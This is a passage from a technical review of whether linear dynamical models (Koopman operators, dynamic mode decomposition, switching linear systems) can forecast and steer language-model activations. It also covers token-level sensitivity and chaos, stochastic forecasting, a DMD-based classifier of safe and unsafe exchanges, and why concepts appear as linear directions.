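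The advantage of four regimes over one is harder to judge because it depends on how the test estimated the active regime. Carson and Reisizadeh define $\gamma_{t,j}$ using only the activations up to step $t$, but they compute it with the forward–backward algorithm, which in its standard form also uses later activations, including the one to be predicted. Suppose a number goes up or down by 1 at random. No forecast can do better than predicting no change, but a model with one regime for "up" and another for "down" will get every step right if the regime is inferred from the outcome. If later activations entered the test, part of the improvement from 0.58 to 0.74 comes from information that a real forecast would not have. The single-regime scores don't have this problem, so 0.51 to 0.58 is the safer estimate of what a linear rule can predict one sentence ahead.

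The fitted rules are also specific to a model. The switching system trained on Llama-2-70B's answers to grade-school maths problems scored 0.73 on the same kind of text, 0.65 on the same model's answers to general-knowledge questions, and 0.48 on Mistral-7B's answers to the maths problems. These scores are for the 40 compressed coordinates. If those coordinates hold half of the full activation's variance and the system predicts none of the rest, a score of 0.73 means it explains about 0.37 of the full variance.

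### Predicting where a text ends up

Carson and Reisizadeh also tested a longer horizon. They collected about 3,000 reasoning texts of around 50 sentences each from Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, some with misleading prompts inserted. After each sentence they asked the model whether a false claim was true, and turned the probabilities of "True" and "False" into a belief score between 0 and 1. A switching system with three regimes predicted whether the final score would be above 0.5 with 88 per cent accuracy for Llama and 85 per cent for Gemma. A single linear rule was 55 and 52 per cent accurate, little better than chance.

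This is the closest any of these studies comes to a long-range forecast, but it predicts only one yes-or-no outcome per text. The scores clustered near 0 and 1, so a model could identify the right cluster while getting most activations along the way wrong. Trajectories simulated from the fitted system also matched the real ones in the distribution of final scores and the timing of shifts, but a model can match these overall statistics without accurately predicting individual trajectories.

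The equations have awkward consequences for steering. The switching probabilities $T_{ij}$ do not depend on the activation, so in this model adding a steering vector can never cause a switch to another regime. If the regimes are real phases of reasoning, causing such a switch may be the most important thing a steering vector does. The model also copies the part of the activation outside the 40 directions unchanged from one sentence to the next, so the effect of adding a vector at right angles to all of them would never fade.

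### Why a small one-step error is not enough

Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, shows mathematically that even the best possible one-step rule can predict poorly over longer stretches. Take a single number that follows

$$z_{t+1} = a z_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where each $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise with variance 1. The best prediction of the next value is $a z_t$, and its mean squared error is 1. Running the rule freely for $H$ steps gives the prediction $a^H z_t$, with mean squared error

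$$\frac{1 - a^{2H}}{1 - a^2}.$$

For $a = 0.9$, where the variance of $z$ is 5.26, the results are:

| Steps ahead | Mean squared error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 4.29 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 5.08 | 0.03 |

This rule is exactly right, unlike the inaccurate rules that made the error grow in earlier examples. Its error still grows because every step adds unpredictable noise. The one-step error stays at 1, so it doesn't reveal the growth.

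Better training does not help in this case. In *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) fitted the rule to simulated data and measured an error of 0.998 after one step and 5.10 after 16. Training on predictions eight steps ahead gave practically the same errors.

A one-step score also does not determine how quickly the predictions get worse. Carson and Reisizadeh's single regression had an $R^2$ of 0.51. If every component of the activation faded at the same rate, the score would fall to 0.26 after two sentences and 0.07 after four. If instead half of the variance came from a topic that stays fixed throughout the text, and the other half was new in every sentence, the score would stay near 0.5 however far ahead the model predicted, and only a free-running test could distinguish this case from the first.

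Steering requires predicting the difference a push makes, rather than the whole activation. In Hong's example, two runs with identical noise that start 1 apart are $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ apart after eight steps, although by then the position of either run is almost unpredictable. So a push's effect may be predictable even when free-running error is large. But the noise cancels only if the push leaves it unchanged, and in a language model the noise includes the choice of each token, which a push can alter.

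Errors also matter more in some directions than others. Hong constructs a case in which part of the activation drifts randomly but does not affect the next token. A model could predict every token probability perfectly while its error in that part grew without limit. A test for steering should therefore convert the predicted activations into logits and compare them with the actual logits, rather than rely only on the average error over all coordinates.

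Nonlinearity adds another source of error, because a rule that correctly predicts the average next state can still give the wrong average when applied twice. Wang, Cai and Hong give the example $z_{t+1} = z_t^2 + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, again with noise of variance 1. From $z = 0$, the best one-step prediction is 0, and applying the rule again also gives 0. The true average after two steps is 1, because the squared noise from the first step averages 1.

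Another of their experiments supports using several past activations. A point moves around a circle with a little noise, and the predictor receives only its horizontal position. The point could be on the upper or lower half of the circle, so its horizontal position doesn't reveal whether it is about to move left or right. A neural network given only the current position had an error of 0.778 after 16 steps, because its flexibility could not make up for the missing information. With the last eight positions as input, the error was 0.056, even when training used only one-step predictions. The experiment does not show that delay coordinates would work as well on a language model's activations.

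### Eigenvalues as a training signal

*ReLaX* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses DMD on token-level activations to train reasoning models. A known problem with reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers is that a model's answers become more alike as training goes on, and it stops finding better ones. The method is meant to prevent this by keeping the model's activation dynamics varied.

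The procedure first collects final-layer activations $x_t$ across the tokens of the original model's answers. It uses them to train a dictionary of observables

$$g(x) = \sigma(Wx),$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $\sigma$ squashes each entry to a value between 0 and 1. The training minimises the residuals of the candidate eigenfunctions, and $W$ then stays fixed. During reinforcement learning, DMD fits a separate matrix to the observables of each new answer. The variance of the sizes of its eigenvalues is the answer's dynamic spectral dispersion. If the sizes are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the dispersion is zero. If they are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it is 0.107. The training objective rewards high dispersion, but only in answers that score above the average for their question, and it restrains answers whose dispersion becomes too large.

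In ordinary reinforcement learning, dispersion and the variety of the model's token choices both fell sharply within the first 50 training steps, but both stayed higher with ReLaX. After training with ReLaX, Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 8.3 and 5.3 points higher than before across seven benchmarks that combine images and text. The larger model averaged 53.2, compared with 52.5 for the best earlier model of its size.

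These gains don't show that the fitted matrices predict activations. DMD returns eigenvalues for any sequence, including one in random order, and their spread could correlate with how varied an answer is even if the predictions were poor. The observables also don't include the activation's own coordinates, so recovering an activation from a predicted observable would require a decoder.

*DMDIntel* (2026) also applies DMD to activations across tokens, with and without delay coordinates, but uses the modes to explain outputs. It ranks input tokens by how strongly the change each one makes to the activation aligns with the leading modes. This ranking could be useful even if the fitted matrix forecasts activations badly.

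### Telling safe text from unsafe text

A fitted matrix can also serve as a classifier. Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026), in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, fit one extended DMD model to safe responses and another to unsafe ones, and do the same for prompts. For a new exchange, they compute every model's one-step error at every token. With $e_{u,k}$ and $e_{s,k}$ for the errors of the unsafe and safe models at step $k$ of the prompt or response, the score is

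$$\Delta = \sqrt{\sum_k e_{u,k}^2} - \sqrt{\sum_k e_{s,k}^2}.$$

A low score means the unsafe models predicted the exchange better, and the classifier labels the exchange unsafe if the score falls below a chosen threshold.

The vectors in this study come from separate embedding models that process the finished text, not from the activations of the model that wrote it. The embedding models produce 1,024 or 4,096 numbers per token. On 12,000 exchanges from the Aegis safety dataset, the best version had an F1 score, which balances missed unsafe exchanges against false alarms, of 77.0 per cent. Using responses alone gave about 73 per cent, and a language model fine-tuned for the task reached 86.8 per cent. The method grew out of *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), which used two fitted models to separate correct answers from hallucinated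 ones. *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* (2026) develops the theory of when two such classes can be told apart.

Classifying a text is much easier than predicting its next activation, because small differences add up over many tokens. Suppose one coordinate follows $x_{t+1} = 0.1\,x_t + \varepsilon$ in safe text and $x_{t+1} = -0.1\,x_t + \varepsilon$ in unsafe text. The correct rule explains only 1 per cent of the variance in the next value, so it is useless for forecasting. Yet over 150 tokens, comparing the total errors of the two rules classifies the text correctly about 89 per cent of the time. With ten such independent coordinates, the classification is almost always right.

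The classifier might not depend on dynamics. Unsafe exchanges tend to involve different subjects and words from safe ones, so the two models are fitted to different regions of the embedding space, and each may have smaller errors in its own region. Shuffling the tokens' vectors before fitting and testing would show how much of the accuracy comes from their order.

Even accurate classification would not be enough for steering. The two matrices describe how another network's vectors change along finished text. They have no term for an intervention on the model that generates the text, so they cannot predict what a steering vector will do, though they might help decide when to steer.

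### Reasoning steps without tokens

Some models do part of their reasoning without writing tokens. COCONUT feeds the model's final activation directly back in as the next input, and CODI does the same after passing it through a small extra network. Because no token is randomly sampled between steps and each final activation directly influences the next, a linear model should be more likely to work here than in ordinary text generation.

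Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied versions of both methods built on GPT-2-small, with six such steps for each of 8,792 maths problems. They compared the length of each move with that of the one before. In CODI the moves tended to get shorter, while in COCONUT they grew sharply at the third step. Extra training that tied each step to a written line of reasoning removed this jump.

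Shrinking moves suggest that a path is settling down, which would help keep a linear model's errors small, but they do not establish this, because the lengths of moves along one path do not show whether neighbouring paths converge or separate. Duraipandian and colleagues use DMD to plot the trajectories and its eigenvalues to assess stability. A simple free-running test here would be to fit a matrix to some of the problems, then predict the remaining five activations of each new problem from its first.

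## What does the choice of each token do to a linear model?

The final activation at each generation step can vary continuously, but the software reduces it to a single token before the next step begins. Pushing that activation slightly therefore has almost no effect on later steps unless it changes the next token, and then the effect can be large. A linear model cannot reproduce this threshold, because it predicts that doubling a push doubles its effect.

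### When two tokens nearly tie

Suppose the model uses greedy decoding, and its logits after "The dog chased" are 2.00 for "cat" and 1.99 for "ball". A push that raises the logit of "ball" by 0.005 doesn't change the choice, but one that raises it by 0.02 or 0.04 changes the choice to "ball". If "cat" had led by 3, none of these pushes would have changed the token.

A push that changes no token can still affect later steps through the key-value cache. While the pushed and unpushed runs share the same tokens, the difference between their activations can grow or shrink smoothly, and a linear model might describe it well. Once a token differs, the next pass starts from a different token embedding, and the distance between the two embeddings doesn't depend on the size of the push.

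In greedy decoding, the chosen token changes exactly when another token gains more on the leading token than the gap between their logits. Even rounding errors can cause this. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters in two 16-bit number formats, one of which rounds eight times as coarsely as the other. Depending on the model and task, the two formats produced different greedy texts for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts.

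With TinyLlama-1.1B, 59 of 100 maths problems led to different texts. In 30 of the 59, the top two logits were exactly tied at the first token that differed. At comparable points in the texts that agreed, the median gap between the top two logits was 5.9. The rounding error accumulated through the layers was about the same in both groups, so the size of the gap distinguished them. In the other 29 problems, the gap was at least 0.001, and Du and colleagues attribute these differences to errors built up over earlier steps.

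Finer rounding makes such changes rarer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's greedy answers across computing set-ups. Over 90 per cent of the answers diverged in the coarser 16-bit format, compared with 2.2 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

Many of these differences are harmless. When Qwen2.5-3B solved programming problems in the two 16-bit formats, its texts matched in 26 per cent of cases, but the programs gave the same test results in 98 per cent. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) uses the term "forking token" only for a token whose replacement leads to a very different outcome.

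Steering can work by changing one such token. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three maths problems in which weakening a single activation direction linked to token frequency left the start of Llama-3.2-3B's greedy answer unchanged. In one of them, the unmodified model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its calculation. The modified model wrote "invited" instead of the comma and reached the correct answer. These examples are hand-picked, but they show how a modest intervention can have its whole visible effect at one step.

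### Small changes to a prompt

Jaca, Török and Benedek made such changes deliberately in *Chaos in reason*. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 28 layers, with greedy decoding. The prompts were open-ended, such as a request for a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They added random vectors, typically between 0.00025 and 0.0005 long, to the prompt's lookup-table vectors and compared the resulting runs. A much smaller change would disappear in rounding, and a much larger one would alter the first generated token.

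Within one generation step, the change grew quickly in the first layers, levelled off in the middle layers and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to $r^{0.993 \pm 0.007}$, where $r$ is the size of the original change, so doubling $r$ multiplied the later change by 1.99. Near-proportional growth is unsurprising for such small changes. A second model, Phi-4-mini, behaved the same way.

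The pattern was different across generation steps. At first both runs chose the same tokens, and the distance between their activations stayed small or shrank. Once they chose different tokens, the distance jumped and soon levelled off. About 90 per cent of pairs behaved this way.

Jaca and colleagues also restricted attention to the most recent $w$ tokens to test whether it carries the hidden difference forward. With $w = 1$, each token attends only to itself, and the runs never diverged. With slightly larger windows, the runs diverged almost at once. With medium-sized windows, they again never diverged. The researchers think this is because the changed prompt drops out of the window once identical tokens have filled it. With large windows, the prompt stayed within reach, and the runs diverged after a delay.

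### Is this chaos?

A chaotic system is deterministic, and its motion stays bounded without settling into a repeating pattern. Nearby trajectories separate exponentially, so a small initial distance $d_0$ grows roughly as

$$d(t) \approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$, the largest Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Jaca and colleagues argue that greedy generation fits this description. It is deterministic, normalisation keeps the activations bounded, and tiny changes eventually produce different texts. Plots of when a trajectory returns close to its earlier points resemble those of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. The final-layer trajectories also appear to occupy far fewer dimensions than the 1,536 available.

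The evidence for exponential growth is weak. Exponential curves generally fitted the measured distances poorly, and the estimated exponent was negative until the first differing token. The positive values came from the jump at that token. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of $\lambda$, so they use the number of tokens before the first difference instead.

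A system without exponential growth could produce the same pattern. Suppose the hidden difference shifts the gap between the top two logits by a constant amount $\delta$. Eventually the text reaches a token where that gap is smaller than $\delta$, and the runs separate. Such near-ties should occur at a rate roughly proportional to $\delta$, so a change ten times smaller would take about ten times as long to alter a token. Under exponential growth, the same reduction would only add a fixed delay of $\ln 10/\lambda$ tokens. Measuring the delay over a wide range of starting sizes would distinguish the two, but rounding in 16-bit arithmetic leaves only a narrow range to test.

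The trajectory results also come from a single small model with greedy decoding. When the researchers sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6, the low-dimensional structure in the last layer broke down. So there is good evidence for sensitivity to small changes but much weaker evidence for chaos in the strict sense, and that weaker evidence may not apply to sampled text.

### A loop without discrete tokens

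Removing the discrete choice does not make generation linear. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed models the average of all token embeddings, weighted by probability, instead of the embedding of one chosen token. A small change in the logits then always changes the next input, but the effect is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and large when the probability is spread over several tokens.

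Because this loop is continuous, nearby runs can separate smoothly, and Jones could calculate Lyapunov exponents from the network's derivatives. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a steering vector 6 to 8 per cent as long as a typical activation made the loop chaotic at 30 per cent of the tested combinations of strength and temperature. At the other combinations, the loop mostly settled into repeating text. The concept used to build the vector made little difference. Over a wider range of settings, a vector built from philosophical sentences made the loop chaotic at 6.8 per cent of combinations, compared with 7.6 to 12.5 per cent for three random vectors of the same length.

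Chaotic systems often lack the eigenfunctions that an exact lifted model needs, so a chaotic continuous loop can be as hard to model linearly as one with discrete tokens. However, this loop keeps the prompt fixed and feeds back only one vector, whereas ordinary sampled generation adds each new token to the text. Jones notes that the two are different systems.

### Averages respond smoothly

Sampling makes single texts less predictable, but it makes their average behaviour smoother. Suppose "cat" and "ball" are exactly tied, no other token has a noticeable probability, and the temperature is 1. Raising the logit of "ball" by 0.1 raises its probability from 0.500 to 0.525, and raising it by 0.2 gives 0.550, so the average effect is nearly proportional to the increase in the logit. If the software uses the same random numbers with and without the 0.1 increase, the token switches from "cat" to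 "ball" in only 2.5 per cent of runs and stays the same in the rest.

Koopman theory has a version for random systems that follows such averages. Let the next state depend on the current state $x$ and a fresh random draw $\omega$, so that $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, \omega_t)$. In a language model, $x$ would be the whole context and $\omega$ the random number that selects the token. As Colbrook, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond expectations*, define it, the Koopman operator gives the expected next value of an observable:

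$$(\mathcal{K}g)(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[g(F(x,\omega))\big].$$

The operator is linear because expectations are. Applying it $n$ times gives the expected value of $g$ after $n$ steps, but not how widely individual runs scatter around it. To find the scatter, one also has to follow $g^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[g(x_n)\big] = \mathcal{K}^n(g^2)(x_0) - \big(\mathcal{K}^n g(x_0)\big)^2.$$

Randomness can make the operator easier to work with. According to *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023), random systems typically have separate eigenvalues, unlike many deterministic chaotic systems.

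If a language model's state is its whole context, the operator amounts to Pakniyat's exact linear model, the matrix of transition probabilities between texts. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, estimate that this matrix has about $10^{9632}$ nonzero entries for GPT-3. They could compute the matrix only for a toy model with two tokens and a context of up to three tokens, which has 14 states. At a temperature of 1, the toy model's state probabilities stopped depending on the starting text after about 300 steps. At a temperature of 2 this took about 30 steps, and at 0.2 it had not happened after a million.

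Even if someone could store GPT-3's matrix, its eigenvalues would reveal little about a short answer. Every step makes the text longer until the context window is full, so the system can't return to an earlier state before then, and all the nonzero eigenvalues come from texts that already fill the window. A usable linear model therefore has to track a few chosen observables, which generally makes it an approximation even for averages.

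### A cheerful or gloomy text

Suppose each sentence of a text is either cheerful or gloomy, and the tone of the next sentence depends only on the tone of the current one. After a cheerful sentence, the next is cheerful with probability 0.9. After a gloomy one, it is cheerful with probability 0.2. If $p_t$ is the probability that sentence $t$ is cheerful, then

$$p_{t+1} = 0.9\,p_t + 0.2\,(1 - p_t) = 0.7\,p_t + 0.2.$$

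This rule is linear apart from a constant, and its solution is

$$p_t = \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.7^t\left(p_0 - \tfrac{2}{3}\right).$$

The observable that equals 1 for a cheerful sentence and 0 for a gloomy one, minus 2/3, is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.7. The starting tone therefore matters 30 per cent less with each sentence:

| Sentences after the start | Probability of cheerful, from a cheerful start | Probability of cheerful, from a gloomy start |
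|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Among 1,000 texts with a cheerful start, about 723 will be cheerful five sentences later, and the actual number will usually be within 30 of that. For a single text, the same model gives 0.72, but the sentence will be either cheerful (1) or gloomy (0). The best guess, "cheerful", is wrong 28 per cent of the time. More data or a better dictionary would not reduce this error, because the probabilities are already exact.

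Colbrook and colleagues give a general bound on this error. The probability that an observable misses its expected value by at least $a$ is at most its variance divided by $a^2$. For one text after five sentences, the variance is 0.20, so the probability of missing by 0.5 or more is at most 0.80, which is a weak guarantee. For the average of 1,000 independent texts, the variance is 0.0002, so the probability of missing by 0.05 or more is at most 0.08.

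### Separating randomness from a bad model

Randomness also makes the residual check for spurious eigenvalues less reliable, because the check compares an observable's actual next value with the predicted one. The eigenfunction in the example is exactly right, but its residual is 0.71 once cheerful and gloomy sentences have reached their long-run proportions. A modeller using a strict limit would discard it.

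The remedy in *Beyond expectations* is to record two independent next states, $y$ and $y'$, from each starting state $x$. The modeller then multiplies the two prediction errors instead of squaring one of them:

$$\frac{\sum_j \big(\varphi(y_j) - \lambda\varphi(x_j)\big)\big(\varphi(y'_j) - \lambda\varphi(x_j)\big)}{\sum_j \varphi(x_j)^2}.$$

The random parts of the two errors are independent, so their product averages to zero and only the model's error remains. In the example, the result approaches zero as the amount of data grows. Such pairs are hard to collect in many physical experiments but easy to collect with a language model, which can continue the same context twice with different random numbers.

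In *Using Composition Operators to Linearize LLM Semantic Transformations*, Chowdhury, Chen and Edelman (2026) fitted a linear map from embeddings of prompts to embeddings of whole responses, using a separate embedding model. Averaged over 25 rescaled directions, the map accounted for about 68 per cent of the variance in summaries and 53 per cent in creative writing, compared with 13 per cent when prompts and responses were randomly paired. The figure for creative writing might be lower because the responses depend less linearly on the prompt, or because the same prompt allows more varied responses. Sampling several responses to each prompt would help to distinguish these explanations. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the language model as deterministic and leave the random case to future work.

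### Forecasting a rate and guaranteeing a text

Suppose steering raises the probability that a cheerful sentence is followed by another cheerful one from 0.9 to 0.95, and the probability that a gloomy sentence is followed by a cheerful one from 0.2 to 0.4. The long-run share of cheerful sentences then rises from 67 to 89 per cent. A linear model fitted to steered texts could forecast that share accurately. But about 40 per cent of steered texts that start with a cheerful sentence would still contain a gloomy one in the next ten, because $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$.

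The purpose of the steering determines which of these numbers matters. An average of 89 per cent may be enough for someone who wants a generally cheerful chatbot. When the aim is to prevent harmful replies, a forecast of their rate is useful, but some will still occur. If steering reduces the rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a million replies will still include about 5,000 harmful ones. No steering vector of finite length can make the probability of an unwanted text exactly zero under unrestricted sampling, because the softmax gives every token a positive probability.

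Tone is also only part of a real text's state. Two gloomy texts may have very different chances of becoming cheerful, depending on their subject or on an instruction many sentences earlier. A model that tracks only tone can therefore be wrong about the average too. Switching linear models add hidden regimes to capture some of this variation, but they still have to predict when a text will change regime.

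Even with greedy decoding, which removes the randomness, single texts can change while the average stays nearly the same. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on 100 maths problems in their two number formats, it solved 27 in the first and 28 in the second. But nine problems were solved only in the first format and ten only in the second, so 19 results changed. With Llama-3.2-3B, which solved about two thirds of the problems, only 2 per cent changed.

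## Do linear dynamics explain why concepts appear as directions?

Researchers can often read a concept such as sentiment or truthfulness from an activation with one linear formula, which treats the concept as a linear function of a single activation. Linear dynamics is a separate idea, that each activation is a linear function of the one before it. Either can hold without the other, and the main explanations of concept directions do not involve dynamics across generation steps.

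### Neither claim implies the other

In the earlier example, the next value of $x_2$ is $0.5\,x_2 + x_1^2$. Suppose $x_2$ measures how cheerful a text is. The reading $w = (0, 1)$ then recovers cheerfulness exactly at every step, but no matrix acting on the two coordinates can predict its next value, because of the $x_1^2$ term. Language models have such readings by construction, because their last matrix makes every logit a linear function of the rescaled final activation, however activations change between steps.

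Dynamics can also be linear when a concept is not represented as a direction, as with the days of the week. Suppose Monday is at the point (1, 0) on a circle and each later day is a seventh of a turn further round. In a text that lists the days in order, the same rotation matrix carries each day to the next, so the dynamics are exactly linear. But the day is represented by an angle, and no single coordinate gives its position in the week. The first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Another direction could separate these pairs, but the projection onto any direction rises along part of the circle and falls along the rest. Nor could a single steering vector move every day forward by one.

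Some real models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues list examples at intermediate layers of GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, citing *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) among others. They treat the circle as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept a network uses is a direction. The circle doesn't contradict the weak form, in which some concepts are directions. Part of the day concept is linear, since the first coordinate exceeds 0.8 only on Monday. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) also points out that a linear feature can have more than one dimension, and the circle lies in a plane.

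### What follows if both claims hold

Suppose that activations follow $h_{t+1} = A h_t$ and that $w \cdot h$ reads a concept. A push $v$ then changes the reading $k$ steps later by

$$w \cdot A^k v.$$

As in any linear-input model, the effect is the same for every state. However, the best direction for the push may not be $w$. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = (0, 1),$$

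and think of the first coordinate as a text's subject and the second as its tone. The subject changes slowly and influences the tone. The reading concerns only the tone.

| Steps after the push | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the subject, (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.755 | 0.742 |
| Push the tone, (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

Pushing along $w$ has the larger immediate effect on tone, but that effect halves with every step. Pushing the subject has no immediate effect on tone, but after three steps its effect is six times that of pushing along $w$. An experimenter who measured only the first token would discard the better vector.

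We can rewrite the change as $\big((A^\top)^k w\big) \cdot v$, so among pushes of equal length, the one along $(A^\top)^k w$ produces the largest change after $k$ steps. With no delay, the best push is along $w$. For a delay of one step, it is along (0.5, 0.5), at 45 degrees to $w$, and for three steps it is along (0.755, 0.125), at 81 degrees to $w$. The reading direction stays the best push at every delay only if it is a left eigenvector of $A$, which means that the concept's next value depends only on its current value.

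Whether the two directions count as the same also depends on the coordinates used to measure the angle between them. Yao and colleagues show that a reading and a steering vector respond differently to a change of coordinates. If a matrix $S$ turns $h$ into $Sh$, the steering vector becomes $Sv$ and the reading becomes $S^{-\top}w$. For example, suppose both start as (1, 1) and the change doubles the first coordinate of $h$. The steering vector becomes (2, 1) and the reading becomes (0.5, 1). Adding the steering vector still raises the reading's value by 2, but the cosine between the two directions drops from 1 to 0.8.

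This ambiguity is built into some parts of a transformer. Attention uses queries and keys only through their inner products, so transforming all queries and compensating in the keys does not change the model's output. Angles between queries therefore have no fixed meaning. Transforming the queries and keys this way does not change the residual stream, where most steering takes place.

### Different directions within a single step

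Reading and steering can come apart without any dynamics. Park and colleagues start from the end of the network, where the probability of the next word $y$ after a context $x$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}$. Here $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation and $\gamma(y)$ is the word's vector in the last matrix. They suppose that a concept such as gender always shifts the word vector in the same direction $\gamma_W$, so that the difference between "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man". It follows at once that

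$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma_W,$$

with $\alpha > 0$. The direction $\gamma_W$ therefore reads gender from any context.

A steering vector must raise this quantity without changing concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the text is in English or French. If $\gamma_Z$ is the direction for French, the steering vector must have a positive inner product with $\gamma_W$ and a zero inner product with $\gamma_Z$. Suppose $\gamma_W = (1, 0)$ and $\gamma_Z = (1, 1)$. Adding the reading direction (1, 0) makes the next word more likely to be feminine but also more likely to be French. Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on gender but does not affect the language.

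Park and colleagues then propose a way of measuring angles, called the causal inner product, that makes independent concepts perpendicular. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors. Under this inner product, a concept's reading and steering directions coincide. In Llama 2 7B, they found directions for many concepts, including gender and translation. The perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, an objection Lee and colleagues recount.

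Some evidence suggests that steering vectors may not encode the concepts they are meant to steer. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to write activations as sums of a few vectors from a large list. If a steering vector encoded its concept, the list entry for that concept should be among its main components. Across four steering methods and five layers, the matching entry was in the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time. The autoencoder's limits may partly explain this result, since a steering vector is usually a difference between activations and can look unlike anything the autoencoder saw in training.

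### Why would a concept be a direction at all?

Park and colleagues assume a constant difference between word vectors and derive its consequences, so their theory does not explain where that difference comes from. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) looks for the cause in training. Training penalises the model for giving the actual next token a low probability. This penalty, the softmax and the solutions that gradient descent tends to find together favour linear structure. Lee and colleagues stress that both theories' guarantees cover only the last layer, whereas steering for sentiment and similar concepts works best in the middle of the network.

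Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give an architectural explanation that also applies to earlier layers. A transformer passes information through several linear maps, including the one that turns attention values into an addition to the residual stream. They consider any feature that such a map can extract and that occurs in more than one context. By definition, there is a vector $w_f$ for which $w_f \cdot h$ depends only on the feature's value, where $h$ is the activation. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, their activations can differ only at right angles to $w_f$. The information about the feature therefore lies in a subspace that is the same in every context, a result they call the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem.

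The definition already assumes that the feature can be extracted linearly, which is most of the conclusion. The explanation depends on the premise that later parts of the network must read the feature through linear maps, which is only partly true. Attention scores depend on products of two activations, and Saurez and colleagues accept that the theorem may not hold for features used there. They also do not determine when the subspace is a single direction.

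One experiment tested the premise by replacing the usual last matrix of a two-layer transformer with a small nonlinear network and training the model on division modulo 97. In some runs, the model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear readout of the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear readout also succeeded. A nonlinear output layer can therefore work without linear structure in the activations, which supports the architectural account. However, the runs varied so much that the output layer cannot be the only influence.

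Another prediction was less well supported. If a feature has the same direction in every context, the activation for the word "France" should point in that direction and help to recognise "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, the best attention head classified 83 per cent of such descriptions correctly among five countries, but only 52 per cent of sentences among six emotions. In GPT-2-small, the best head scored 17 per cent on emotions, no better than guessing, although the model's own output probabilities picked the right emotion half of the time. The model therefore had information about the emotion, but the activation for the emotion word did not provide a direction for recognising it in any single head.

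### Does Koopman theory add an explanation?

Saurez and colleagues' theorem and Koopman theory use "invariant" in different senses, so the shared word does not link them. In the theorem, an invariant subspace is one that is the same in all contexts. In Koopman theory, an invariant set of observables is one that is closed. In the example of subject and tone, $w = (0, 1)$ reads tone in every context, but tone alone is not a closed set, because its next value depends on the subject.

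Chowdhury and colleagues offer the closest translation between the two fields. They treat a feature as an observable of the text. The coordinates of an activation are a finite list of observables, and their linear combinations form a small subspace of all possible features. A concept is a direction if it lies in this subspace, and the dynamics are linear if the next value of every coordinate also lies in it. Koopman theory can describe both conditions but doesn't explain why either should hold. Chowdhury and colleagues note that it is not clear in advance why the features of a prompt and those of its response should be linearly related.

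The linearity of the Koopman operator cannot explain why concepts appear as directions, because the operator is linear for every system, including those whose concepts appear as circles or spirals. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) summarises the theory as a guarantee that any sufficiently regular nonlinear system becomes linear when lifted to a high-dimensional space. *Deep Ridgelet Transform* (2023) concedes that the operator's definition "seems a trivial rewriting" and says its value lies in how the operator acts on sums of functions. *Koopman Operator, Geometry, and Learning* (Mezić, 2020) extends the framework to nonlinear representations with finitely many dimensions, a class that includes the angle for the day of the week.

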